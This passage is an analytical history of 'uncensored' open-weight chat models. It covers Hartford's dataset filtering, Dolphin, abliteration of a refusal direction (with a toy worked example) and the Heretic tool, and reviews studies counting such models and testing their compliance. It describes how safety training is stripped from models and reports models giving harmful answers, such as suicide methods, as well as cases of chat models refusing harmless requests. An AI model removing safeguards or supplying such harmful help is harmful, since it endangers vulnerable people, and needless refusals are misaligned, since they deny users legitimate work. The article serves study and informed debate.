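# Eric Hartford's influence on uncensored open-weight models

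## What did Eric Hartford release in 2023, and how did he justify it?

Eric Hartford is a software engineer who became known in 2023 for publishing "uncensored" chat models, which were existing models he had retrained to refuse fewer requests. In May he put several of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, then wrote an essay, "Uncensored Models", on how he had made them and why he thought they should exist. Microsoft had laid him off the year before, according to Stuart Thompson's New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (2023). ChatGPT had dazzled him, then frustrated him by refusing to answer some of his questions on ethical grounds.

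A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights on its own servers, so users can send it questions but cannot alter it. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The important one in early 2023 was LLaMA, which Meta released to researchers and which soon leaked to the public. LLaMA was a base model, which could continue a piece of text but had not learned to answer questions. Developers turned it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case thousands of instructions paired with answers. People also call the resulting model a fine-tune.

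### Where the refusals came from

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines a request because of its safety training. Early open chat models learned to refuse from ChatGPT, which developers used to generate tens of thousands of training answers because writing them by hand was slow. WizardLM, the LLaMA fine-tune that Hartford worked on first, was trained on 70,000 instruction-answer pairs generated this way. ChatGPT declined some of the instructions, and its refusals went into the dataset alongside the real answers. A model trained on this data learned when to refuse and how to word its refusals. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford likened this to a big brother teaching a little brother.

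Hartford took an example from WizardLM's data. The instruction sets up a game in which the player is a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, using the last letter of each. The answer in the dataset is a refusal to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage", even though the espionage is fictional. The puzzle is also impossible, since there are five quotations and thirteen letters, and a useful answer would have pointed that out. Training on enough pairs like this one can teach a model to react to the word "spy" and ignore what the user wants.

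### What existed before Hartford

Other people had noticed the problem and started on a remedy. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Uncensored*, users of Vicuna, another LLaMA fine-tune, asked for a version without the refusals. Some complained that the model was "woke", while others blamed the refusals on companies' fear of lawsuits and bad press. One poster guessed that most people wanted such a model for sexual content, but personally wanted it for fiction, after ChatGPT treated a request for romance novels as inappropriate.

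By then an anonymous user, anon8231489123, had published a filtered copy of Vicuna's training conversations, last updated on 12 April 2023. According to the posters in *Uncensored*, the filter cut the data from about 100,000 conversations to about 48,000. It also removed conversations in languages other than English, so the drop overstates how many contained refusals. One poster estimated that training on the filtered data would cost roughly $96 for the smaller Vicuna and $200 for the larger. Somebody trained a "free" Vicuna, but a disappointed tester reported that it still lectured users about drugs.

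On 5 April 2023, Hartford praised Vicuna on his blog and asked its makers for their training data, because he wanted to train larger versions and mix in his own data. He did not mention refusals in the post, and a week earlier he had listed a content moderation system among the basic components of a ChatGPT clone.

In the essay, Hartford credits the anonymous dataset and says he rewrote its filtering script to work on WizardLM's data. Both the demand for uncensored models and the technique therefore predated his work. He added a set of finished models trained on a newer dataset, and explained them publicly under his own name. Other developers were also arguing about limits. Thompson describes a rift at Open Assistant, a chatbot that some 13,500 volunteers had helped build, between those who wanted safety measures and those who wanted none.

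### Dataset filtering

Hartford's method, dataset filtering, changes only the training examples. He deleted the answers in which ChatGPT had refused or moralized, then trained on the rest.

Hartford started from the LLaMA base model rather than modifying the finished WizardLM. He repeated the original WizardLM training procedure as exactly as he could, but with most of the refusals removed from the data. Keeping the procedure unchanged made sense because it had already produced a capable assistant, and because any change in the model's behavior would then most likely come from the missing examples.

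Hartford removed 15,026 of the 70,000 original pairs, a little over a fifth, leaving 54,974, according to Simon Willison's *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (23 May 2023). Hartford's file has "unfiltered" in its name, although it is the one that went through the filter. When Willison sampled the deleted pairs, he quickly found some that had nothing to do with ethics. One contained an instruction to find the most frequent digit in a text but included no text, and ChatGPT had apologized and asked for it.

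The script dropped every answer that contained any phrase from a long list, including "I'm sorry,", "morally", "respectful" and "I'm an". It would therefore delete a short story in which a character says "I'm an engineer", but keep a refusal that used none of the listed phrases.

Willison did not count the harmless deletions, but they do not seem to have hurt the models much. Nathan Lambert wrote in *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* (Interconnects, 2023) that the uncensored Wizard models beat the originals on automatic tests of helpfulness.

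Hartford's claim that he was also removing "biased answers" is harder to believe. A commenter on his essay asked how anyone could identify bias automatically, and whether the result would just be a new bias in another direction. The phrases Willison quotes catch apologies and moral vocabulary, but would not catch an answer that favors one political side in neutral language. The roughly 55,000 answers that remained after filtering still came from ChatGPT.

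### May 2023

Hartford released three of the models before he published the essay. The smallest WizardLM-Uncensored, with 7 billion weights, was out by 5 May 2023, the date of TheBloke's *WizardLM-7B-uncensored-GGML* (2023), a quantized copy (one compressed to run on ordinary computers). Hartford uploaded the 13-billion-weight version on 9 May, according to the file history of Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* (2023). Featherless' *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored* (2023), a hosting company's listing, gives 11 May for the third model, which Hartford made by applying the same method to a different chatbot. He published the essay around 15 May, judging by the time stamps on its illustrations, and wrote that he was doing so because many people were asking how he had made the models.

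### The case for uncensored models

The essay begins its case with a concession. Hartford calls OpenAI's alignment, by which he means the values and refusals trained into ChatGPT, "actually pretty good" for general purposes. He thinks it "unarguably a good thing" that popular public chatbots resist dangerous questions such as how to build a bomb, and he notes that alignment also protects the company that runs the service. His claim is that this should not be the only kind of model. He gives four reasons:

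1. American popular culture is not the only culture. ChatGPT's values are broadly American and, in his view, liberal, and "every demographic and interest group deserves their model".
2. Refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need a villain who does terrible things, adults may want erotic roleplay, and a person may be curious about how a bomb works without any wish to build one.
3. The computer belongs to the user. His toaster, car, lighter and knife do what he wants, and a model on his own machine should too: "I do not want it arguing with me."
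4. Alignment should be composable, meaning that people should be able to add whichever kind they like as a separate layer. For that, he says, they need a model that follows instructions but has no alignment yet.

He also treats uncensored models as inevitable. In his interview with Thompson, he compared them to the printing press and the car, which people might have delayed by "another decade or two" but could not have stopped. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because someone worried about misuse might think a delay of that length worthwhile.

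The second reason is probably the strongest, and the spy puzzle directly supports it. The defense of a model with no restrictions at all depends more on the third and fourth reasons, which are easier to dispute.

### Is it like a toaster?

Hartford published objections to his own position in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain why he was wrong, saying it would be more civil than his human critics. GPT-4 objected that people could use an uncensored model for harassment, incitement or misinformation, that "every interest group" includes hate groups, and that a compliant answer may still be a bad one. It also argued that AI, unlike a toaster, has far-reaching effects on society and so needs some form of accountability, and that filtering a dataset cannot settle a fundamentally ethical and legal question. Hartford then asked for a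 reply in his favor, which stressed free speech, user responsibility and the punishment of actual misuse. He found validity on both sides but judged his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

The toaster objection is sound, but the toaster is the weakest of Hartford's comparisons. Knives, cars and lighters can all hurt other people, and the law mostly leaves their owners in control and punishes them if they do harm. The second GPT-4 text uses the car this way, arguing that societies regulate driving and hold drivers accountable instead of banning it. But cars have number plates and drivers have licenses. A model running on a private computer has neither, so even if its user is responsible for any harm, often nobody else will know what the user did.

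There is some evidence that this matters. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that the developers of open models cannot monitor what people ask them. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit it cites, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. This is some evidence of interest in misuse but very little evidence of harm, because it is one person's boast and does not show which model he used or whether he learned anything he could not have found elsewhere.

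A bigger problem with Hartford's argument is that owning his computer gives him a reason to run what he likes on it, but not much of a reason to give the same model to every stranger who wants it. His concession about public chatbots has the same problem, because nothing prevents someone from downloading an uncensored model and putting it behind a public website. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he expected people to deploy such models once they were capable enough, whatever warnings came attached. Under the warning on QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, a larger model in the same series, users are responsible for whatever they do with the model, and publishing its output is the same as publishing their own words, but the warning does not restrict what they can do.

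### Who adds the second layer?

GPT-4's rebuttal barely addresses the layering argument, although it is the most technical of Hartford's four arguments and the one he included in his model cards. The card for the 30-billion-parameter model describes the aim as training a WizardLM without built-in alignment, "so that alignment (of any sort) can be added separately", for instance through a small add-on trained on human feedback.

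This order of work has a precedent in Anthropic's published method, which, as Lambert explains in Interconnects, trains a helpful model first and uses it to build one that is both helpful and harmless. He granted that the uncensored models follow this logic but doubted that they were in its spirit. Anthropic completes both steps before releasing a model, while by his account people in the open community had reached only the first as of June 2023, and it was unclear who would pay for the second. They also had a reason to skip it, since training a model to be harmless tends to lower its scores slightly, and many users chose models by their scores.

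Hartford's claim that composable alignment "must" start from an unaligned model is too strong. Developers can fine-tune an aligned model towards other values, and later techniques such as abliteration remove refusals from a finished model by editing its weights. Still, a dataset without OpenAI's refusals makes it easier to give a model different values, which helps, for example, a religious group that wants its own model.

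People can also remove an alignment layer that someone else has added. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) write in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that bad actors can "trivially subvert" the safeguards of open-weight models. They propose measuring the "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Layering therefore gives choices to people who want some form of alignment, but it doesn't stop people who want none. This objection applies as much to the original WizardLM as to Hartford's version. It is an objection to open weights in general, and anyone who accepts open weights has already accepted most of the risk.

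### How uncensored were they?

WizardLM-Uncensored had some guardrails, although the card for QuixiAI's 30-billion-parameter model includes the warning "An uncensored model has no guardrails". The New York Times tested WizardLM-Uncensored for a July 2023 article, and Thompson reported that it declined some prompts, including one on how to build a bomb. But it offered several methods of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar prompts.

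The article does not include the number of prompts the newspaper tried or the size of the model it used, so we can't infer from the test how often the model refused. The test does show that some refusals remained after filtering, and that they did not match the danger of the requests very well, since the model refused to help with bombs but helped with other ways of hurting people. The most likely explanation is that the phrase list missed some refusals in the training data and the model generalized from those few examples. The base model, LLaMA, may also have contributed, since it was trained on a vast amount of human writing, which includes people declining to help with things. The tester who found that the "free" Vicuna still lectured about drugs had run into the same limit of filtering, but the model cooperated once the tester called cocaine a fictional substance.

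404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports similarly uneven results from asking two of Hartford's models for a plan to round up Jews in the United States. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored gave suggestions. A model from Dolphin, the family Hartford started later in 2023, first responded with an explanation of what was wrong with the question and helped only when the reporter pressed it.

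## How did "uncensored" become a standard category on Hugging Face and r/LocalLLaMA?

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had the tag "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). (Heretic is a tool that automates abliteration.) In early May 2023, Hartford had released only a few models, and the larger ones were too big for most people's computers. Other people were responsible for much of the spread, starting with a volunteer who made the files smaller.

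### Fitting a 30-billion-weight model on a home computer

Developers usually publish a model's weights at 16 bits each, which is two bytes. Thirty billion weights therefore take up about 60 GB, far more memory than most home computers have. Quantization reduces the number of bits used to store each weight, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same 30 billion weights take up about 15 GB.

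Four bits can represent only 16 values. To limit the loss of precision, the software divides the weights into small blocks, often of 32, and stores a scale for each block so that the 16 values cover that block's range. The scales also take up some space.

The best-known redistributor of 2023 was TheBloke, the account of Tom Jobbins. Jobbins published 14 quantized versions of Hartford's largest WizardLM, ranging from 13.6 GB at 2 bits to 34.6 GB at 8 bits. The basic 4-bit file was 18.3 GB and needed 20.8 GB of memory. The file was larger than the 15 GB in the example because the "30B" model has about 33 billion weights and the scales bring the average to roughly 4.5 bits per weight. Jobbins described the 8-bit version as almost indistinguishable from the original, but too slow and demanding for most users.

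A file of this size was a novelty to users of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models at home. In one of the forum's most popular posts of 2023, a user marveled at having "a 20 gig file" that can answer almost any question offline.

Jobbins credited the models to Hartford and did not change how they behaved. He titled the page for the 30-billion-parameter model *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML* (GGML is a file format) and reproduced Hartford's model card, including the warning about guardrails and the argument for adding alignment separately. Anyone who found the model through TheBloke therefore also saw Hartford's name and a short version of his reasoning.

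TheBloke also had a large audience. By September 2023 the account was the "unofficial go-to resource" for quantized models, according to *theBloke's Impact* (maddes8cht, 2023), which praised its speed, reliability and documentation. Users alerted Jobbins to new releases, and one opened a thread called *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored Came Out!! @TheBloke* to tell him about Hartford's second model. Other accounts then copied his quantized versions. One such page, *WizardLM 7B uncensored GGUF*, still has Hartford's model card at the bottom, under his name.

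Copies of Hartford's models seem to have stayed popular longer than the originals. QuixiAI's page for the original WizardLM-30B-Uncensored showed 170 downloads in a month, while a user's list on Hugging Face shows 3,140 for TheBloke's copy of a similar Hartford model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored. The comparison is rough because these are different models.

### The dispute of May 2023

Within days of the first release, a user reported WizardLM-7B-Uncensored to Hugging Face. The report, titled "Legal issue(s)", was the fourth thread on the model's discussion page. It was posted no later than 8 May, the date of the sixth thread, *You're doing gods work son*, in which Delcos (2023) praised Hartford.

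Somebody then posted on r/LocalLLaMA that this user was threatening and harassing Hartford, and was trying to get him fired from Microsoft and his model removed. The post, whose title ended with "He needs our support," comes first in LLM Finetuning's */r/LocalLLaMA Yearly*, a list of the forum's top posts of the year. The list seems to date from the summer of 2023, when the forum was a few months old, so first place means less than it would now. Still, the post ranked above the announcement of a way to fine-tune large models on a single graphics card, which mattered a great deal to members.

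Part of the reason was probably that many of them already felt under attack. The second post on the list accuses OpenAI of wanting to "crack down on open source LLMs", and another defends the publication of LLaMA as free speech after two US senators wrote to Meta about it. A complaint to Hugging Face about one man's model was easy to see as another attack.

The forum post gives only the supporters' version of events, and its title is not good evidence that anyone threatened Hartford. The complaint may have had some merit. Hartford had labeled the model with the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use, but Meta did not allow commercial use of LLaMA. On 11 May, *update license* (Ezi, 2023) proposed changing the label to "other", which the page now shows. The change may have had nothing to do with the complaint.

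The threat to Hartford's job was probably empty. The post described him as working at Microsoft in May 2023, but Thompson reported that the company had laid him off in 2022. Thompson is more likely to be right because he interviewed Hartford, and 404 Media also described Hartford as a former Microsoft engineer later in 2023.

Hugging Face left up both the model and the 13-billion-parameter version, which had attracted a thread on the site titled "THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL". Hartford published his essay about a week after the report. The dispute may have brought him some of the questions that led him to write the essay, though the models would have attracted questions anyway.

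Uploaders to Hugging Face write their own tags, so the site did not have to create a category for uncensored models. The page for the 7-billion-parameter model is tagged "uncensored", and anyone can search for other models with the same tag. Hartford also put the word in his models' names, and redistributors kept it, so each new copy added another search result for "uncensored".

### George Sung's Llama 2 model

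Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. By 22 July, the developer George Sung had posted a model card for an uncensored version, *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored*, according to its file history on Hugging Face. He had trained it in about 19 hours on a single graphics card.

Sung could move this fast because he took a ready-made dataset from Hartford, as well as the general idea. He wrote on his Hugging Face model card that his training conversations came originally from Hartford's "wizard_vicuna_70k_unfiltered", the filtered dataset behind Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored. He downloaded Llama 2 from TheBloke, whom he also thanked for quantizing the finished model.

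The model reached most of its users through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs open-weight models with a single command. On Ollama's *llama2-uncensored* page, the company credits the model to Sung and a collaborator, Jarrad Hope, explains that they followed Hartford's method, and links to his essay. The page showed 2.4 million downloads, and a later copy shows 2.6 million. The number of users is smaller, because one person can download a model many times. Sung's Hugging Face page, by comparison, had only 1,257 downloads in the month before 23 September 2024.

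Ollama also promoted the idea in a blog post, *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (1 August 2023), which called Hartford's essay "a great read" and recommended three uncensored models: Sung's, Hartford's Wizard-Vicuna and one from Nous Research. Ollama praised the Nous Research model for the "absence of OpenAI censorship mechanisms".

The post compares Sung's model with Meta's chat version of Llama 2 on five harmless prompts. Sung's model answered all five. Meta's model refused to say who made Rose promise never to let go in *Titanic*, citing people's privacy. It also refused to provide a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo" and to name the book that contains "God created the heavens and the earth", the latter because someone might find the reference offensive.

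Ollama's examples were a much more appealing advertisement for uncensored models than prompts about bombs. They don't measure how often Meta's model refused, since Ollama chose the prompts. The uncensored answers also weren't always good. When asked how to make Tylenol, Sung's model gave a recipe that combined "paracetamol or acetaminophen", which are two names for the same drug, with ingredients such as aspirin.

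### Was Sung's model more toxic?

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested 28 models, including Sung's, on 2,400 prompts. An automatic classifier then judged whether each reply was hateful towards a group. These are the shares of replies that it classed as toxic:

| Prompts | Llama 2 base model | Meta's chat model | Sung's model |
|---|---|---|---|
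| All 2,400 | 9.2% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 selected as severely toxic | 15.2% | 7.8% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 selected at random | 2.2% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 400 about race, gender, age or religion | 11.5% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

Hawkins and colleagues treated Sung's model as a modification of Meta's chat model, which would mean that removing the refusals raised its toxicity from 6.3% to 10.0%. But Sung wrote on the model card that he started from the base model, which scored 9.2% (9.3% in the paper's appendix). If so, the model had no safety training for him to undo, and his fine-tuning would have raised toxicity only slightly. Meta's fine-tuning of the same base model reduced it by about a third.

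Almost all the gap between Sung's model and Meta's comes from the severely toxic prompts. On the 400 prompts about particular groups, Sung's model did slightly better, although a difference of one percentage point there is only four replies. The researchers cut off each reply after 50 tokens (a few dozen words) and looked only for hateful language, so their results do not show how readily any of the models would help someone do something dangerous.

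### Dolphin

Dolphin was more ambitious than Hartford's work on WizardLM, where he had removed refusals from a dataset that other people had made. In *Dolphin*, an undated announcement from the end of June 2023 or later, Hartford wrote that he wanted to reproduce Orca, a Microsoft project that had trained a fairly small model on detailed explanations by GPT-4. He expected Microsoft to release the model but keep the data, so he and a group of volunteers built their own version.

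Their dataset had about 1 million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from GPT-3.5, roughly 80 times as many as the filtered WizardLM data. They removed refusals and moralizing, as Hartford had before, and released the dataset under a license that allowed commercial use. Hartford planned to train six models on it, using base models from several companies. He thanked TheBloke "for quantizing and amplifying", both of which Jobbins had done for him.

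Training on this much data was expensive. On 30 August 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for open source AI developers. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (2023), Matt Bornstein and Rajko Radovanovic listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among valuable projects, alongside making models run on low-powered machines. The first round of grants covered "uncensored LLM fine-tuning", according to The Decoder's *Open source AI projects get a much-needed boost with new grant program*.

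Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had paid for Dolphin's computing. He said it had no control over the project beyond deciding whether he should thank it publicly. The firm did not disclose the amount. It also funded TheBloke, who compressed uncensored models, and the developer of a popular interface for running models at home.

404 Media reported the grant under a headline saying that the AI "Will Tell You How to Kill Yourself". When its reporter asked a 7-billion-parameter Dolphin model about suicide, it first gave a warning and a hotline number, but it described methods when he insisted. Dolphin's answers to some questions were more cautious than those of Hartford's earlier work. Asked why some races have lower IQs than others, Dolphin rejected the premise, while WizardLM-7B-Uncensored replied that there was "some evidence" for an explanation. The reporter asked only a few questions,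 but the suicide question matters more than most because someone in crisis might well insist.

Hartford replied that the information was already in the base model, and repeated his layering argument. He thought alignment belonged "in the hands of the service providers", so that Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood could each have their own AI. In the essay, he had instead stressed the rights of a person using his own computer. The argument about service providers is easier to defend, since a provider can add safeguards and answer for them. But it doesn't cover the reporter's test, because the reporter ran the model on his own machine, without a provider.

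Dolphin kept growing despite the criticism. In December 2025, Ollama's library listed eight Dolphin models with about 6.6 million pulls in total. They ranged from 1.1 billion to 120 billion weights, and one was built on Microsoft's Phi. The most popular, Dolphin 3.0, had 3.5 million pulls. Its description promotes it as a general-purpose model for coding, math and other tasks. Only four of the eight descriptions include the word "uncensored", and Dolphin 3.0's is not one of them. Some users probably wanted a good free model and did not care much about refusals.

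### How big is the category now?

The most detailed count comes from the research company 10a Labs. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They then had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 pages they found. The result was 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. (They also found 547 merged models and 178 datasets.)

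Making uncensored models and copying them had become largely separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts had made one, and 61% of these had made only one. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, had published 2,905 copies and took requests from the public. TheBloke was not among the top five copiers.

One of the three, Triangle104, selected models by looking for words such as "uncensored" in their names and descriptions. Because the label could now get a model copied, developers who wanted an audience had a reason to use it.

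Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. Dolphin accounted for 499 of them, or 30%. The researchers attributed Dolphin's share mainly to Ollama, which makes Dolphin available with a single command, and also to the large number of models Hartford had published. Ollama appeared in the documentation of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face.

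They classed 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning developers had designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. One developer had built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on a Dolphin model. But most of the 1,643 applications were obscure. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of likes), an average of seven each.

These figures have several weaknesses. GPT-5 classified each page once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The researchers counted pages rather than distinct models, and they saw only public pages. On GitHub they searched partly by model name, which may favor families with distinctive names like Dolphin. The biggest problem for judging Hartford's influence is that the data start in January 2024, more than seven months after his first models came out, so the study can't show how much of the early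 growth was due to him or to TheBloke. Dolphin's 30% is good evidence that Hartford was later important to developers, but not that he started the trend.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and named WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as a prominent example. The study started with 1,218 known cases and used machine learning to trace related models. Its total can't be compared with the 3,471 from 10a Labs because it includes any model without proper safeguards, even base models such as Mistral 7B, which had no refusal training to remove.

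### Can Hugging Face still remove a model?

Garcia and colleagues argue that deleting an original model no longer achieves much, because copies survive on other accounts and on Ollama. Their main example is Triangle104, whose account and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. They write that its 936 compressed copies persist elsewhere, but this is an assumption because they did not track the copies afterward.

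There is better evidence from April 2024, when Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxicity. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. WizardLM 2 was not an uncensored model, but any open weights can be copied the same way. The user who reported Hartford's model in May 2023 was probably also too late to stop copies from spreading, since TheBloke had one online by 5 May.

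## How did later methods of removing refusals change the practice?

Hartford could filter WizardLM's training data because that data was public. Companies that release a chat model's weights often don't release its training data. For his uncensored Llama 2, Sung therefore started from the base model and lost whatever else Meta had trained into the chat version. In 2024, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, found a way to remove refusals from a finished chat model without retraining it.

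### Refusal as a direction

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce. In the chat models they tested, refusal depended largely on a single direction, meaning a pattern of numbers that an activation can contain more or less of. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the direction causes refusals and doesn't merely accompany them.

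Suppose that a model's activations had only two numbers, and that a harmful request produced (5, 5) and a harmless one (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaled down to length 1, the direction separating the two requests is (0.6, 0.8). To find how much of it an activation contains, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

- Harmful request: 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7
- Harmless request: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

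Removing the direction means subtracting however much of it each request's vector contains. One request becomes (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the other becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (0.8, −0.6). The later parts of this toy model now receive the same input for both requests, so they cannot refuse only one of them.

A model's activations have thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves most other information about the request in place. Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model can add anything along that direction.

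Later research found that refusal involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and reports a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled replies to tasks that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Hartford's phrase list didn't distinguish between these, which is why it deleted an apology for a missing text. Removing one direction also left other components of refusal in place. These findings matter to researchers, but much less to someone who just wants a model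 that refuses less often.

### From a research result to a hobby

The researchers published a blog post and a working notebook. A developer using the name FailSpy adapted the notebook and posted a collection of modified models. On 13 June 2024, Maxime Labonne explained a simplified version in a Hugging Face post, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. The title made the method's purpose clear even to readers who had never heard of activations. The post had 918 upvotes by September 2026, though upvotes don't show how many readers tried the method.

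Abliteration doesn't need the original training examples or the training run that dataset filtering requires. It saved less money than this might suggest, because training had also become cheap. Bahrad Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that used further training to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

Abliteration was not obviously easier at first, either. Filtering requires a list of phrases and enough knowledge to run a training job. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the study by 10a Labs, both methods took some technical knowledge before November 2025, and abliteration in particular required an understanding of a model's internals. People who copied a published notebook needed less knowledge. Abliteration's clearest advantage in 2024 was that it worked on a company's finished chat model, even if nobody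 outside the company had seen the training data.

The disadvantage was some loss of ability. Labonne found that his abliterated model scored lower than the original on every benchmark he ran. Additional training recovered most of the loss, except in math. Hartford's filtered WizardLM models, by contrast, had beaten the originals on automatic tests of helpfulness. The comparison is weak because it covers only a few models and the tests were different. Still, removing a direction from a finished model may do more damage than never training it to refuse, because the model might use the same direction for other things.

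### Heretic

Abliteration became much easier in November 2025, when the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a tool that reduced the process to a single command. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that it can take as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior employee at a leading lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. He exaggerates how hard it used to be. About 640 accounts had published an uncensored model before Heretic appeared, and few of them can have belonged to people that senior.

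Heretic still had a large effect on output. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 new original models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before it, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had made at least one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055 in the later period, or about 92 new makers a month, compared with 29 before.

The timing suggests that Heretic was a major cause of the increase, though it doesn't explain all of it. Heretic accounted for none of the new models in October 2025 and for 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. In early 2026 it accounted for 54% of about 338 new originals a month. If other methods produced the rest, they were producing around 155 a month, well above the earlier average of 89. Part of the difference may be growth during the 22 months that the earlier average covers. Some of the 155 may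 also be unlabeled Heretic models, since 21% of all the originals gave no indication of how they were made.

Heretic's users were also more likely to make more than one model. About 49% stopped after one, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning. One account, MuXodious, used Heretic on 72 families of base models in 79 days. But when a model takes minutes to make, a new upload is much weaker evidence that anyone is interested in it than it was in 2023, when Hartford had to train each one.

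There is no sign yet of a matching jump in use. The number of new GitHub applications that used or recommended uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. That growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, and Garcia and colleagues attribute it to Ollama.

### Why the counts disagree

Published totals for uncensored models differ by thousands, mostly because the people counting included different things.

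| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | 2024 | About 600 |
| NPR | The same | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Sokhansanj | Pages matching keywords for modified models | Up to 9 September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Original uncensored models | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Originals and compressed copies | The same | 11,635 |

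NPR's total covers only one technique but is higher than the 3,471 originals made by all techniques, probably because Hugging Face lists each compressed copy of an abliterated model as another abliterated model. NPR's tenfold rise is also compatible with the roughly fourfold rise that Garcia and colleagues found, because NPR compared the total number of models at two dates, while Garcia and colleagues compared the number of new models per month.

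Sokhansanj's total includes copies, as well as models from 2023. He searched for "uncensored" and "abliterat*", but also for looser terms such as "roleplay" and "unlock", and kept ambiguous cases, so some of these models may never have had refusals removed. Garcia and colleagues checked the pages their search found with GPT-5, which rejected 30% of them, so a search without that check probably overcounts.

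### Do the modified models comply?

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models, because their labels showed only what their makers claimed. The test used 50 unsafe prompts covering subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and dangerous instructions. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Model size had no consistent effect on compliance. Some of the most compliant models came from makers who had combined abliteration with further fine-tuning.

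GPT-5 graded the replies, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether a model had complied. The choice of models is a bigger concern than the grading. He picked large, recent models from different families instead of sampling at random, and the five unmodified models did not include the originals of all 20 modified models. One of the five, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some prompts counted as unsafe because they conflicted with Chinese rules on topics such as social stability, and unmodified models often answered those. None of these problems comes close to explaining a gap of 60 percentage points.

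Sokhansanj also concludes that makers can get a model to comply without making it less capable. His evidence for this is weaker. About 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the unmodified models, but a model can get worse at math without producing nonsense. Labonne's benchmarks, which measure ability more directly, showed a loss.

Five accounts received 60.6% of the 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj could track, and 20 accounts received 85.8%. The abstract attributes the 60.6% to the "top 5%" of providers, which must be a slip, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be about 65, and the top 20 alone received far more than 60%. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* repeats the slip and gives the figure as a share of models instead of downloads. The leading account was the redistributor mradermacher, so these figures don't mean that only a few people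 make uncensored models.

The journal published a two-page correction to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* on 14 January 2026. Drexel University's public record of the correction (Sokhansanj, 2026) does not describe what changed, so it is safest to check exact figures against the corrected text.

### The Venice edition of Dolphin

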